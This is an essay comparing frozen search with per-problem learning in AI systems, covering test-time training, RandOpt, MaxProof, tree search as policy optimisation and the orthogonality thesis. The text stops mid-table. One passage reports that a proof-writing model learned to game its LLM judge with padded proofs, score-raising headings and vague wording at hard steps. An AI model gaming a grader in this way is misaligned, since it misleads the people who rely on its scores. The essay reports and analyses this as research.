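This exchange rate compares multiples of compute rather than absolute amounts, so it doesn't show that training is worthwhile for a single game. Training a network to play almost perfectly on the nine-by-nine board took nearly three hours on one graphics card. A similar card could run about 1,000 evaluation games per second, though many of those were on smaller boards. At that rate, three hours is enough for roughly ten million games. Training on that scale makes sense only if the network will play many games.

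Per-problem learning can't spread its training compute across many problems in this way, but it has to improve performance on only one problem, so by Jones's explanation it should need less training than a general player. The Hex experiments also show why training might be needed at all. As a snapshot searches more nodes, its strength rises and then levels off, and only a better-trained network gets past that limit.

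### Why brief training can be enough

Test-time training can work with only a few dozen steps per item, as it did on ARC puzzles. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) propose that so little training can help because even a large model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which makes the concepts interfere with each other. In their account, brief training on examples close to the test item lets the model ignore the concepts that don't matter there and represent the others more accurately.

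In one experiment, researchers used a frozen vision model to describe each picture with 512 numbers. For each test picture, they found the 50 most similar training pictures and retrained only the final layer of a classifier on them. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.4% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and from 98.6% to 99.0% on handwritten digits.

The researchers then ran ten of these specialized final layers on the whole test set. Accuracy fell only to 77.0% on ImageNet, but it fell to 36.4% on digits, so the layers specialized for digits had lost much of the general model's ability.

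To examine the concepts, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the 512 numbers as a combination of a few concepts from a list of 4,096. A test picture's 50 neighbours together used about 180 concepts, but a classifier restricted to about 40 for each neighbourhood did as well as one that could use them all.

Their mathematical model compares the two kinds of training. Let d₁ be the number of concepts, d₂ the number of dimensions, s the number of concepts active in one item, k the number of neighbours, and σ² the amount of noise in their labels. Up to a constant,

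local error ≤ σ² · s · log(d₁/s) / k

In one constructed case, a single model for all items has an average error of

global error = 1 − d₂/d₁

With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the global error is 0.875, only slightly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Adding more concepts moves the global error closer to 1 but barely raises the limit on the local error, because that limit depends on the logarithm of d₁. The result depends on assumptions that the autoencoder experiments support only approximately.

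This theory predicts that a larger model should gain less from test-time training, because its concepts overlap less. Hübotter and colleagues observed this in all three settings they tested, which included language models. This could be one reason large frozen models have caught up on ARC. However, the training examples in the study came with correct labels, so the theory doesn't directly cover a system that learns from rewards for its own attempts.

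### Are there specialists all around a large model?

A second theory is that large models already have many useful specialists close by, so that even a random change to the weights will often find one. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this with a method called RandOpt:

1. The program makes up to 5,000 copies of a model and adds a little random noise to every weight.
2. It scores each copy on a small set of training examples.
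3. It keeps the best copies, typically 50, and has them vote on each new question.

With the same training compute, RandOpt matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO in most settings. The share of random weight changes that helped grew with model size, and the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt on others. RandOpt failed on the very small GPT-2 and on networks without pretraining. Gan and Isola conclude that once pretraining is good enough, it hardly matters which method is used to find weights specialized for a task.

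The comparison gave RandOpt an advantage, because its answers came from 50 votes while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered once. Much of the gain also came from formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers that were already correct in the required format, and 12.3 points from correcting wrong answers.

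Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and showed that most of them don't require changing the weights. They kept the model frozen and gave each "copy" a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, applied only to the model's output. They selected the best copies and took votes as before. For comparison, they also sampled ordinary answers from the frozen model and took a vote. The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 votes for every method except the original model.

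| Task | Original model | Random weight changes | Random token preferences, frozen | Ordinary samples, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

The frozen version with token preferences had only 1,000 copies to choose from, while the version with weight changes had 5,000. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000, they found no reliable difference in 22 of 28 model-task combinations. On weaker models, selecting good copies helped more than voting alone, but it didn't matter much whether the copies differed in their weights.

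Most of RandOpt's success seems to come from producing varied answers, filtering them and voting. A frozen model can do all of that, so *Neural Thickets* is weak evidence for updating weights. Useful specialist models may still exist near a model's weights, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge.

### Problems the model never solves

The cost condition assumes that training will work, which is least certain on the hardest problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) sorted the 30 questions of AIME 2025 into hard, medium and easy groups by how well a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did on them before reinforcement learning. The model failed all 32 attempts at each hard question, and was right in 3.8% of its attempts at the medium questions and 22.7% at the easy ones. Training on other mathematics problems greatly improved its results on the easy questions,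 but it still had no successes on most of the hard ones. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect ("the rich get richer") and proposes a training method for hard problems called Never Give Up.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) gives some evidence that repeated training on the same hard problems can work. When a model was trained repeatedly on 60 hard problems that it occasionally solved, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. It did not improve on the 293 hard problems that were not revisited. This supports training on the target problem itself, but is less encouraging for methods like AlphaProof's, which train on other problems and rely on the gains carrying over to the target. But AlphaProof's variants are much closer to their target than one competition problem usually is to another.

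Another remedy is to make the problem temporarily easier. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint whenever every attempt at a problem fails. The hint names the knowledge the problem requires without revealing the answer or the steps. The model then tries again, ideally producing a few successes it can learn from.

Updating the weights has a further difficulty on a single theorem with a yes-or-no checker, because the first success is already the proof. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) suggests how late the learning would come. The researchers trained small models in an artificial puzzle world where the right action was sometimes rare. Each run either learned that action everywhere or never learned it, and the odds of learning it were about even when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success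 was 35.

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each group has 16 attempts, it takes about 35,000 attempts to get 35 groups with at least one success. A frozen model would need about 1,000 attempts on average for its first success, and could then stop. The number 35 depends on the model and the training settings, but any method that needs several successes on the target problem must keep searching after a frozen model would have stopped. Per-problem reinforcement learning can therefore reduce search only if it learns from something short of a full solution to the target, such as AlphaProof's solved variants or TTT-Discover's scores for partial progress.

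It is also hard to predict how much training a problem will need. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that a model often makes no visible progress on a hard problem for many steps and then abruptly starts to solve it. Until then every reward is zero, so the rewards don't indicate which problems are close to a breakthrough. Some problems may never reach one. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that many hard examples stayed unlearnable even though the model sometimes solved them.

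### Could a frozen model have found the same solutions?

Giving the original model many more attempts can test whether training extends its abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K questions that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. With a program to check the answers, sampling would have done as well as training on these questions.

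Some papers report the opposite result in harder or more specialized settings. *AuXSpec* (2026) studies a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier one never did, and missed only one that the earlier one had solved. Even with 8 attempts per problem, it solved more than the earlier model did with 256. In the controlled experiments of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the trained model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts that the original almost never solved within 1,024.

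These experiments show that weight updates can take a model beyond what its frozen version finds with a large but finite search. But they all used ordinary reinforcement learning on many problems, so they don't show that training on one problem alone would do the same. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on hard problems increased the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts, but gradually made it worse at easy ones. This is one reason for optimism about temporary specialists, because getting worse at easy problems doesn't matter for a model that the system will discard.

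Few studies of test-time training compare it with a frozen model on equal terms. In TTT-Discover's main comparison, for example, only the trained model could build on earlier solutions. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* made the comparison more even by giving each method 320 attempts in total on five kernel-writing tasks. The frozen model made 64 independent attempts per task and, on all five tasks, found a correct kernel that ran faster than the reference. At the training run's best checkpoint, 30.6% of attempts produced such a kernel, compared with 53.3% for the frozen model.

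Training narrowed the model's outputs, which was especially harmful here because the model assigned low probability to the best kernels. Brief training clearly failed, but this is limited evidence against longer training on one problem. The model trained on all five tasks together for at most five steps, and the frozen model already succeeded in more than half of its attempts, which left little for training to improve.

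### Frozen systems in mathematics

Systems that search with fixed weights now do at least as well in competition mathematics as those that train on each problem. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as did Aristotle, which used retraining. MiniMax's *MaxProof* (2026) reports that the company's M3 model exceeded the gold-medal threshold on both that Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and it describes no weight updates during the search.

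MaxProof treats proofs like a population that evolves. In a typical setup:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each one four times, and summarizes its main idea and its main flaw in a sentence.
2. The program selects four good but different proofs. M3 repairs each one and also rewrites it from a new direction, using the summaries of other attempts.
3. M3 checks the new proofs, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. It stops early if at least two proofs pass all four checks.
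4. The best proofs compete in pairs until one remains.

This produces at most 112 proofs per problem. The summaries address part of Rute's objection, because each new attempt can draw on earlier failures without any change to the weights. But they can carry only what fits in a short text, whereas training can also transfer habits that are hard to put into words.

Without Lean to check its proofs, MaxProof also has to recognise which ones are correct. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the share of problems with at least one correct attempt tends to grow by a similar amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by the same factor, but a system still has to choose the right attempt. MiniMax reports that MaxProof sometimes selected a worse proof than the best one it had found.

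Training on a single problem could make this weakness worse if a language model judges the proofs. When MiniMax trained an earlier model with a simpler judge, the model learned to write longer proofs, with headings that raised its score and vague wording at the difficult steps. The share of proofs that scored well with that judge but badly with an independent one rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. MiniMax therefore used several judges to train M3 and took the lowest score. A frozen model can also produce a flawed proof that the judge scores highly, but it doesn't get better at doing so with each attempt.

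Formal proof no longer clearly favours per-problem training either, since the system that proved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems kept its weights frozen. In research mathematics, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model mostly received a single prompt per problem. This means people gave it little help, but its weights could still have changed while it worked, so the manuscripts aren't evidence for either approach.

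These systems also relied on training done before their weights were frozen. Before MaxProof's search began, MiniMax had trained separate models to write, judge and repair proofs, and combined their skills in M3. MiniMax only had to do that training once, and it helps with every later problem.

### Searching beyond the training budget

Searching longer helps only if the model can keep making progress. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some models improve with more compute only up to the amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond it. A model of the first kind that trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would do no better with a million tokens than with 100,000. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were like this. He calls the ability to keep improving beyond the training amount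 "compute extrapolation" and believes that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

To measure it, Tillman sets a threshold N for compute per task, such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope *p* compares the model's performance at a larger amount of compute C with the earlier trend *f*:

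performance at C = f(N) + p · [ f(C) − f(N) ]

Suppose a model solves 40% of problems at N, and the trend predicts 60% at ten times N. If it solves 50%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of zero means the extra compute achieves nothing. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used per task in training, so they can't easily calculate either number for a commercial model.

The case for training on a hard problem is strong when a frozen model has a low ceiling, because searching beyond that point wastes compute. The case weakens as ceilings rise. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward. TTT-Discover's training also works best under those conditions, so training and longer search compete most directly on such problems.

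Better frozen models also change when training saves compute. In the earlier example, it does so for proofs of seven steps or more. If a stronger model starts with 4 plausible options per step instead of 10, and the same training still cuts them to 3, training saves compute only for proofs of at least eleven steps. At twelve steps, it reduces total compute by a factor of about 11 instead of 650,000.

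## Is a system that learns while it acts still a fixed searcher?

A program can change its own weights and still follow one unchanging procedure, so the answer depends on what has to stay fixed. Let *g* be a problem, including its objective, and let *w* be the weights a system starts with. A frozen searcher with search procedure S returns the answer

S(g; w)

A per-problem learner first applies an update procedure U to get new weights for the problem, and then searches with those:

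w_g = U(w, g), answer = S(g; w_g)

Real systems usually alternate between updating and searching, but U can stand for the whole series of updates.

If the system restores *w* after each problem, the two steps combine into a single function, F(g) = S(g; U(w, g)). Given the same problem twice, F returns the same answer or samples from the same distribution of answers. In this sense the system is as fixed as a frozen searcher. TTT-Discover has this form. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write it as an algorithm that takes a problem description and initial weights and returns the best solution it found. The heuristics are not fixed, though, because different weights guide the search on each problem.

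If the system keeps its updates, its weights after problem *t* are w_{t+1} = U(w_t, g_t), so its behaviour on a problem depends on what came before. Suppose a prover tries induction half the time and contradiction the other half. It solves a problem by induction, and training raises the probability of induction to 80%. If the next problem needs contradiction, a prover that resets its weights takes 2 attempts on average to try contradiction, and one that keeps them takes 5. If the next problem needs induction, keeping the weights cuts the average from 2 attempts to 1.25.

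Even the prover that keeps its weights follows a fixed rule if its whole history counts as part of the input. Every computer program is fixed in that broad sense, so it is more useful to ask whether the heuristics are fixed. A frozen searcher with unlimited time might also find every answer that F finds. The two would then differ only in how much time they need, but that difference is what matters for the claim that one general search procedure can serve any goal efficiently.

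### Tree search as a series of policy updates

The distinction between searching and learning was already unclear in AlphaZero's tree search, which keeps updating its visit counts while the network's weights stay frozen. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that these counts approximate the solution to the same kind of problem that many reinforcement learning algorithms solve when they update a network.

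At each position, AlphaZero's search picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π(a) its probability under the trained policy, n(a) the number of times the search has tried it, and N the total for all *k* actions. Grill and colleagues define the visit share of an action, adding one extra visit to each so that no share is zero:

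π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (k + N)

If λ stands for c · √N / (k + N), the rule becomes

Q(a) + λ · π(a) / π̂(a)

The bonus is therefore large for actions that the search has tried less often than the trained policy recommends. Next, they define a target policy π̄ as the set of probabilities *y* that maximises

Σₐ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ y)

The first term rewards choosing actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises moving away from the trained policy. The solution is

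π̄(a) = λ · π(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Grill and colleagues prove that AlphaZero always picks the action whose visit count has the steepest effect on this objective, and that this action has at most its target share of visits when it is picked. Each simulation therefore moves the visit shares towards the target. If the target stayed constant, no share would differ from its target by more than (k − 1)/(k + N).

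To see what this means in practice, suppose there are two moves with equal probabilities under the trained policy and estimated values of 0.6 and 0.4. With *c* set to 1.5, the target changes like this:

| Simulations | λ | Target for the better move | Target for the worse move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 75% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 96% | 4% |

As the search collects evidence, the target depends less on the trained policy and more on the search's own estimates. If the target stayed constant, the visit shares would be within about one percentage point of it after 100 simulations.

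Reinforcement learning algorithms such as MPO, from 2018, solve a very similar problem but measure the KL distance in the opposite direction. The match also matters in practice. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact target in a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this helped a lot with only five simulations per move, because visit shares are a crude approximation with so few visits. It helped only slightly with 50 simulations.

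We can reasonably think of each position in an AlphaZero tree as having its own small policy that learns during the search. But as Grill and colleagues point out, each policy is a table, so what it learns stays at that position.

### Planning as one step of learning

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) define the resemblance formally in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*. They call a planner and a learning algorithm "update equivalent" if, for any current policy and any decision point, the planner chooses actions with the same probabilities as the learner would after one more update.

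The basic planner simulates many continuations from the current decision point, averages the results for each action, and applies a learning algorithm's update rule to those averages. In the two-move example, a greedy rule puts all the probability on the better move. Mirror descent, a more cautious rule, multiplies each move's probability by e^(η · value) and rescales. With a step size η of 5, the better move gets 73% and the worse one 27%. As the number of simulations grows, the planner's choices converge to the learner's.

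With the greedy rule, this planner is Monte Carlo search, a simple method that builds no tree. Tesauro and Galperin observed in 1996 that this method amounts to one step of policy iteration, a standard learning algorithm.

The cautious version, mirror descent search, makes one update at the current decision point and changes no weights. In the card game Hanabi, it did at least as well as fine-tuning network weights during play, the method Fickinger and colleagues had used to set a record. Both methods averaged 24.62 points out of 25 in the standard game, but fine-tuning took 180 seconds per move and mirror descent search took two. In a variant with more hidden cards, mirror descent search scored 24.28 in two seconds per move and fine-tuning scored 24.18 in 310. The two methods started from different policies of about equal strength. Some of fine-tuning's extra time went on checking whether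 the fine-tuned policy was better than the original, and it usually failed the check.

The step size also behaved like a learning rate. If it was too small, the search missed chances to improve on the original policy, and if it was too large, the search did worse because the new policy strayed too far from the one the simulations assumed.

This equivalence has limits. Sokota and colleagues say that their basic planner doesn't cover tree search, which also revises its choices at future decision points. The learners in their theorem update each decision point from its own results, whereas a neural network update affects many decision points at once. Although the planner acts like an updated learner, it keeps nothing from the update, so it has to start simulating again at the next decision.

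### Permanent and transient memory

A Go program from 2008 shows the relation between search and learning more directly, because it used the same learning rule for both. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, gave it two sets of weights and added their contributions:

Q̄(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ + φ̄(s, a) · θ̄

Here φ and φ̄ list the patterns of stones, up to 3×3 points in size, on the board after move *a*. The weights θ are the permanent memory, which the program learned from 100,000 games against itself. The weights θ̄ are the transient memory, which the program learns during a game from simulations that start at the current position, and clears before each new game.

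The transient memory corrects the permanent one where general knowledge doesn't apply. For example, Go players usually consider a shape called the empty triangle bad, and the permanent memory can learn this. In some positions forming the shape is a good move, and the transient memory can learn that exception without changing the general rule.

In this framework, Monte Carlo tree search is the case with no permanent memory and a transient memory that has a separate entry for every position and move. Test-time training then follows the same design as tree search, but stores what it learns in weights that many positions share instead of in a table.

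Suppose a Go board has four separate local fights, each in one of three states, for 81 possible positions. If the right reply in one fight doesn't depend on the others, what a program learns about it in one position also applies in the 26 others where that fight is in the same state. A program that stores a separate table entry for each position would have to learn the reply 27 times, but one that uses a weight for the local pattern learns it once. Silver and colleagues give a similar example with two places where White threatens to cut Black's stones apart. Their program learned the reply to each cut and could reuse it when the rest of the board had changed, while tree search had to work it out again.

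The permanent memory alone won only 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard benchmark program. The transient memory alone did slightly better than tree search, and the two memories together did much better. *Temporal difference search* (2012), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that their method, which doesn't build a tree, beat a basic tree search with the same number of simulations.

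Silver and colleagues also explain why temporary learning can help even when the rules never change. A program with limited memory can't represent the value of every position accurately, so it may do better by adapting to the positions it is likely to meet next. Hübotter and colleagues apply similar reasoning to large models in their theory of why brief test-time training works.

### The difference that remains

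A system can learn during a search by building a tree or by updating its weights. A tree stores results for the states it has visited, while weight updates can also change how the system handles new states. How much this difference matters depends on the problem. When Anthony and colleagues increased the search in Hex from 200 to 1,600 simulations per move, tree search and Policy Gradient Search both gained much more than a search with a frozen policy and no tree. Learning during the search therefore mattered in Hex, but it made little difference whether the program stored what it learned in a table or in weights. A table is less useful in a proof search, where almost every state is new.

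Memory other than weights can also affect states that a search hasn't visited. A SAT solver's learned clauses do this, and some tree searches share information between positions. MoGo, one of the best Go programs of 2008, judged a move by how well it did both when played immediately and when played later in a simulation. A note in a language model's context can also influence steps the model hasn't reached yet.

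Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare a frozen model to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment but can never internalise the ideas behind it. The comparison fits a model that samples independent attempts better than one that can read its own notes. On some of the same problems, a frozen model with notes did better than a model that was trained.

Because a weight update can affect many answers at once, it can also spoil ones that were already right, whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. This is why temporarily specialized models often get worse at unrelated tasks.

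### Direct and amortised optimisation

We can also distinguish systems by when they optimise. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) calls optimisation direct if the system works out the best response to a situation after encountering it, as a tree search does. Optimisation is amortised if the system learns a mapping from problems to solutions from a dataset, then applies it to new problems. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

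The difference is easiest to see in symbols, adapted here from a reader's comment on Millidge's post. Let R be the score of an answer *y*, *f* a network with weights φ, D a general dataset, and D_g a dataset made from problem *g*.

| Kind of optimisation | Work done in advance | Work done on problem g |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | Find the *y* that maximises R(y; g) |
| Amortised | Train φ on D | Compute f(g; φ) |
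| Per-problem learning | Usually, train φ on D | Train φ further on D_g to get φ_g, then compute f(g; φ_g) or search with it |

Another commenter gave the example of best-of-N sampling, which is direct because it generates many answers each time and compares them using a model that scores them. Training a language model to produce high-scoring answers is amortised, because afterwards a single answer is usually good enough.

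Millidge recognised that most strong systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, for example, used a learned policy to suggest moves for its search. He also described a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation, which suggests that a frozen model is not purely amortised if it reasons at length.

Several readers questioned how sharply direct and amortised optimisation differ. The blogger DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, endorsed the distinction but preferred to treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A commenter there objected that a language model which always outputs its most likely next token is also picking a maximum, and suggested that direct optimisation might instead require a simple, unchanging way of evaluating options. Another pointed out that a network could learn from data to carry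 out a direct search internally. In that case, knowing how a system was trained wouldn't be enough to tell what it does when it runs.

Per-problem learning is direct because the system spends its compute on one problem after seeing it, but it is also amortised, because the system spends that compute fitting a network to examples. AlphaProof spreads the training over variants of one theorem, and an ARC adapter spreads it over about 250 versions of one puzzle. It may be clearest to call per-problem learning a direct search over ways of answering, rather than over answers.

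One of Millidge's readers asked how to classify a system that writes a program to solve a problem for it. TTT-Discover's model does this on the mathematical problems. The network uses its amortised knowledge to write code, the code runs its own direct optimisation, such as gradient descent, and the result helps train the network for the same problem.

Per-problem learning also weakens one of Millidge's conclusions. He argued that an amortised system's behaviour should stay close to its training data, and so be easier to predict before anyone uses it. A commenter replied that a system can use extra compute to generate new data, and may then learn solutions that its original dataset lacked. TTT-Discover does this by training on its own attempts. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far it changes, but the general training data are no longer enough to predict what the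 adapted model will do.

### Four tests

Neither changing weights nor the timing of the optimisation gives a clean line between searching and learning. More specific questions about what a system learns are easier to answer:

1. Does it affect states that the system has never visited?
2. Does it outlast the problem?
3. Does it depend on the objective?
4. Can the system discard it without losing anything useful for other problems?

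The table applies them to six systems as they normally run.

| System and what it learns | Reaches unvisited states? | Outlasts the problem? | Depends on the objective? | Discarded without loss elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRTA*: distance estimates | No | Only for repeated trips to the same goal | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero's tree search in a match: visit counts and values | No | No | Yes | Yes |
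| AlphaProof's test-time RL: network weights | Yes | No, if each theorem gets a fresh copy | Partly | Mostly |
| ARC adapters: a small set of added weights | Yes | No | Yes, on the puzzle's rule | Yes |
| TTT-Discover: a small set of added weights | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Frozen model reasoning at length: text in its context | Yes | No, unless saved as notes | Partly | Mostly |

Some of these answers are judgements rather than measurements. Developers have rarely tested an adapted model on a different objective, for instance.

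By the test of unvisited states, the frozen model belongs with the systems that update their weights, and all four differ from LRTA* and tree search. So the important difference is whether a system's memory generalises or stores each state separately, regardless of where the system keeps it. Weights still have an advantage because they can store habits that are hard to put into words.

Whether a system keeps what it learns from a problem is mostly a design choice. AlphaZero's tree search has only temporary effects during matches, but the same kind of search is the source of permanent learning during training. Hubert and colleagues likewise trained AlphaProof separately on each Olympiad problem but jointly on the benchmark problems.

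What a system learns can depend on its objective to different degrees. LRTA*'s learned distances mislead the agent if the goal moves, while a SAT solver's learned clauses follow from the formula alone, so they stay true even if the user wants a different solution to the same formula. A prover's weights are probably somewhere in between, because they adapt to one theorem but may encode a skill, such as handling remainders, that can help prove or disprove others.

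Always discarding what a system has learned protects the original model from harmful side effects, but it can lose gains like those that ThetaEvolve's circle-packing model carried over to other problems.

By these tests, a per-problem learner that resets its weights after each problem is a fixed procedure that builds new heuristics each time. It differs from tree search mainly in how widely those heuristics apply. If it keeps the updated weights, it becomes a different searcher from one problem to the next, and what it can do efficiently depends on its history.

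### What people still supply

The per-problem learners also depend on parts that don't change while they work. People write most of these parts, and the starting weights come from training that people designed.

| System | Learning rule | Starting point | Source of practice | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRTA* | Correct each estimate from its neighbours | A table of initial estimates | The agent's own moves | A test for reaching the goal |
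| AlphaZero's tree search | Rules for choosing moves and averaging results | A trained policy and value function | Simulated continuations | The rules of the game, with a learned estimate for unfinished games |
| AlphaProof's test-time RL | Expert iteration | The generalist network | Variants from Gemini and a program | Lean |
| ARC adapters | Supervised fine-tuning | A language model, usually with earlier practice on similar puzzles | Held-out examples, rotated and recoloured | The known outputs in practice, but nothing for the final answer |
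| TTT-Discover | Reinforcement learning with the entropic objective | gpt-oss-120b | Its own attempts | A scoring program for each problem |
| Frozen model reasoning at length | No weight updates | A trained language model | Its own text | Often only the model itself |

Much of the systems' performance depends on these fixed parts. LADDER's test-time training, for example, achieved nothing without the right starting weights. The ARC transformations and the examples behind AlphaProof's variants also contain human knowledge about which changes to a problem produce useful practice.

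Systems differ in how much human input they need for each new problem. AlphaProof needs only a formal statement of the theorem, because Lean can check any proof. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept most of TTT-Discover's training settings the same across problems, but each kind of problem needed its own description, scoring program and starting solutions. TTT-Discover's learning procedure is general, but someone must define how to score the objective before it can start.

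None of the six systems changes its own learning rule. A system that did would still need a way to decide which changes to keep, and that method would then be the fixed part. If the system revised its rule for each problem and then restored the original, it would still be a single function from problems to answers, but it would choose more of its procedure after seeing the problem.

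## Does relearning heuristics let one system pursue any goal efficiently?

Relearning might save the idea of a general searcher that could pursue any goal, because only the learning would need to be general, while the heuristics could be specific to the current goal. Whether this works depends on the exact claim, since people have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims about intelligence and goals.

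### Three claims about intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph and argues that almost every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely capable system could therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom argues that this is possible because intelligent search for plans can work "in the service of any goal". In a footnote, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible and adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice.

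The thesis is literally false for some goals, so Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to look up its goal can't function. Armstrong excludes goals like these but keeps impossible ones, such as refuting a basic law of logic. A highly intelligent agent could have that goal, and it would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

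Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds a stronger form of the thesis. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip they made, people could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without any special mental difficulty. According to the strong form, an agent with paperclips as its final goal could do at least as well, without being more complicated or having odd blind spots. The strong form does not cover goals that are hard for everyone. In one of the article's examples, the goal is to make a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe equal zero as often as possible, which no bribe would help people do.

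There are three claims to keep apart:

- The possibility claim: for almost any goal, a highly capable agent with that goal could exist.
- The efficiency claim: no goal makes such an agent harder to build or less efficient, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself.
- The single-system claim: one search procedure could take any goal and pursue it efficiently.

Bostrom and Armstrong defend the possibility claim, and the strong form is close to the efficiency claim. Neither implies the single-system claim, since a different agent could exist for each goal. Arbital says that some agent designs suit only some goals.

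The efficiency claim also depends on how much loss is acceptable. In the discussion under the article, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the loss shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. Christiano also thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even with a standard of only 50% efficiency.

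A small loss might not matter much. In a toy model of Christiano's, two projects compete, and their productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% handicap still has a 48% chance of being more productive than its rival.

### A planner with a slot for the objective

The simplest argument for orthogonality describes an agent with a replaceable objective. The agent considers every plan *a* and picks the one with the highest value of

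Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent follows plan *a*, according to the agent's world model. U(o) is the objective's score for that outcome. The world model doesn't depend on U, so a programmer could replace a U that counts paperclips with one that counts cured patients without changing the rest of the agent.

Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true for agents built this way. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, works with any reward signal, though no computer could run it exactly. Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately predicts the consequences of any action. If people connected it to a human-level system with goal G, that system could use the Oracle to predict the outcome of each option and take the best one, so the two together would act like a superintelligence with goal G.

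The hard part is choosing which options to evaluate. An efficient planner has to ignore nearly all of them, so it needs a heuristic. But a heuristic that suits one objective can mislead the search for another, as it did when the goal moved in the corridor example. Replacing U is easy, but it doesn't update the heuristics that made the old U efficient to pursue.

Armstrong has a second argument that survives this objection. An AIXI-like designer with unlimited resources and goal G, asked to design the best agent for G that could exist in the real world, would build in whatever heuristics G required. To deny the thesis, a critic has to hold that for some goal G, both this designer and a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem must fail.

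This is a good argument for the possibility claim because it allows a different agent, with its own heuristics, for each goal. For the same reason, it doesn't support the claim that a single system can pursue any goal efficiently.

### A tiny free lunch

Some critics of general-purpose search cite Wolpert and Macready's proof, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

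A game with three boxes in a row shows why. Each box is empty or holds one coin, and a player may open two boxes. Under both rules below, the player opens box 1 first. The neighbour rule is based on the assumption that coins lie close together, so the player opens box 2 next if box 1 held a coin and box 3 if it was empty. The opposite rule reverses these choices. The table shows how many coins the player finds under each rule.

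| Boxes with coins | Neighbour rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
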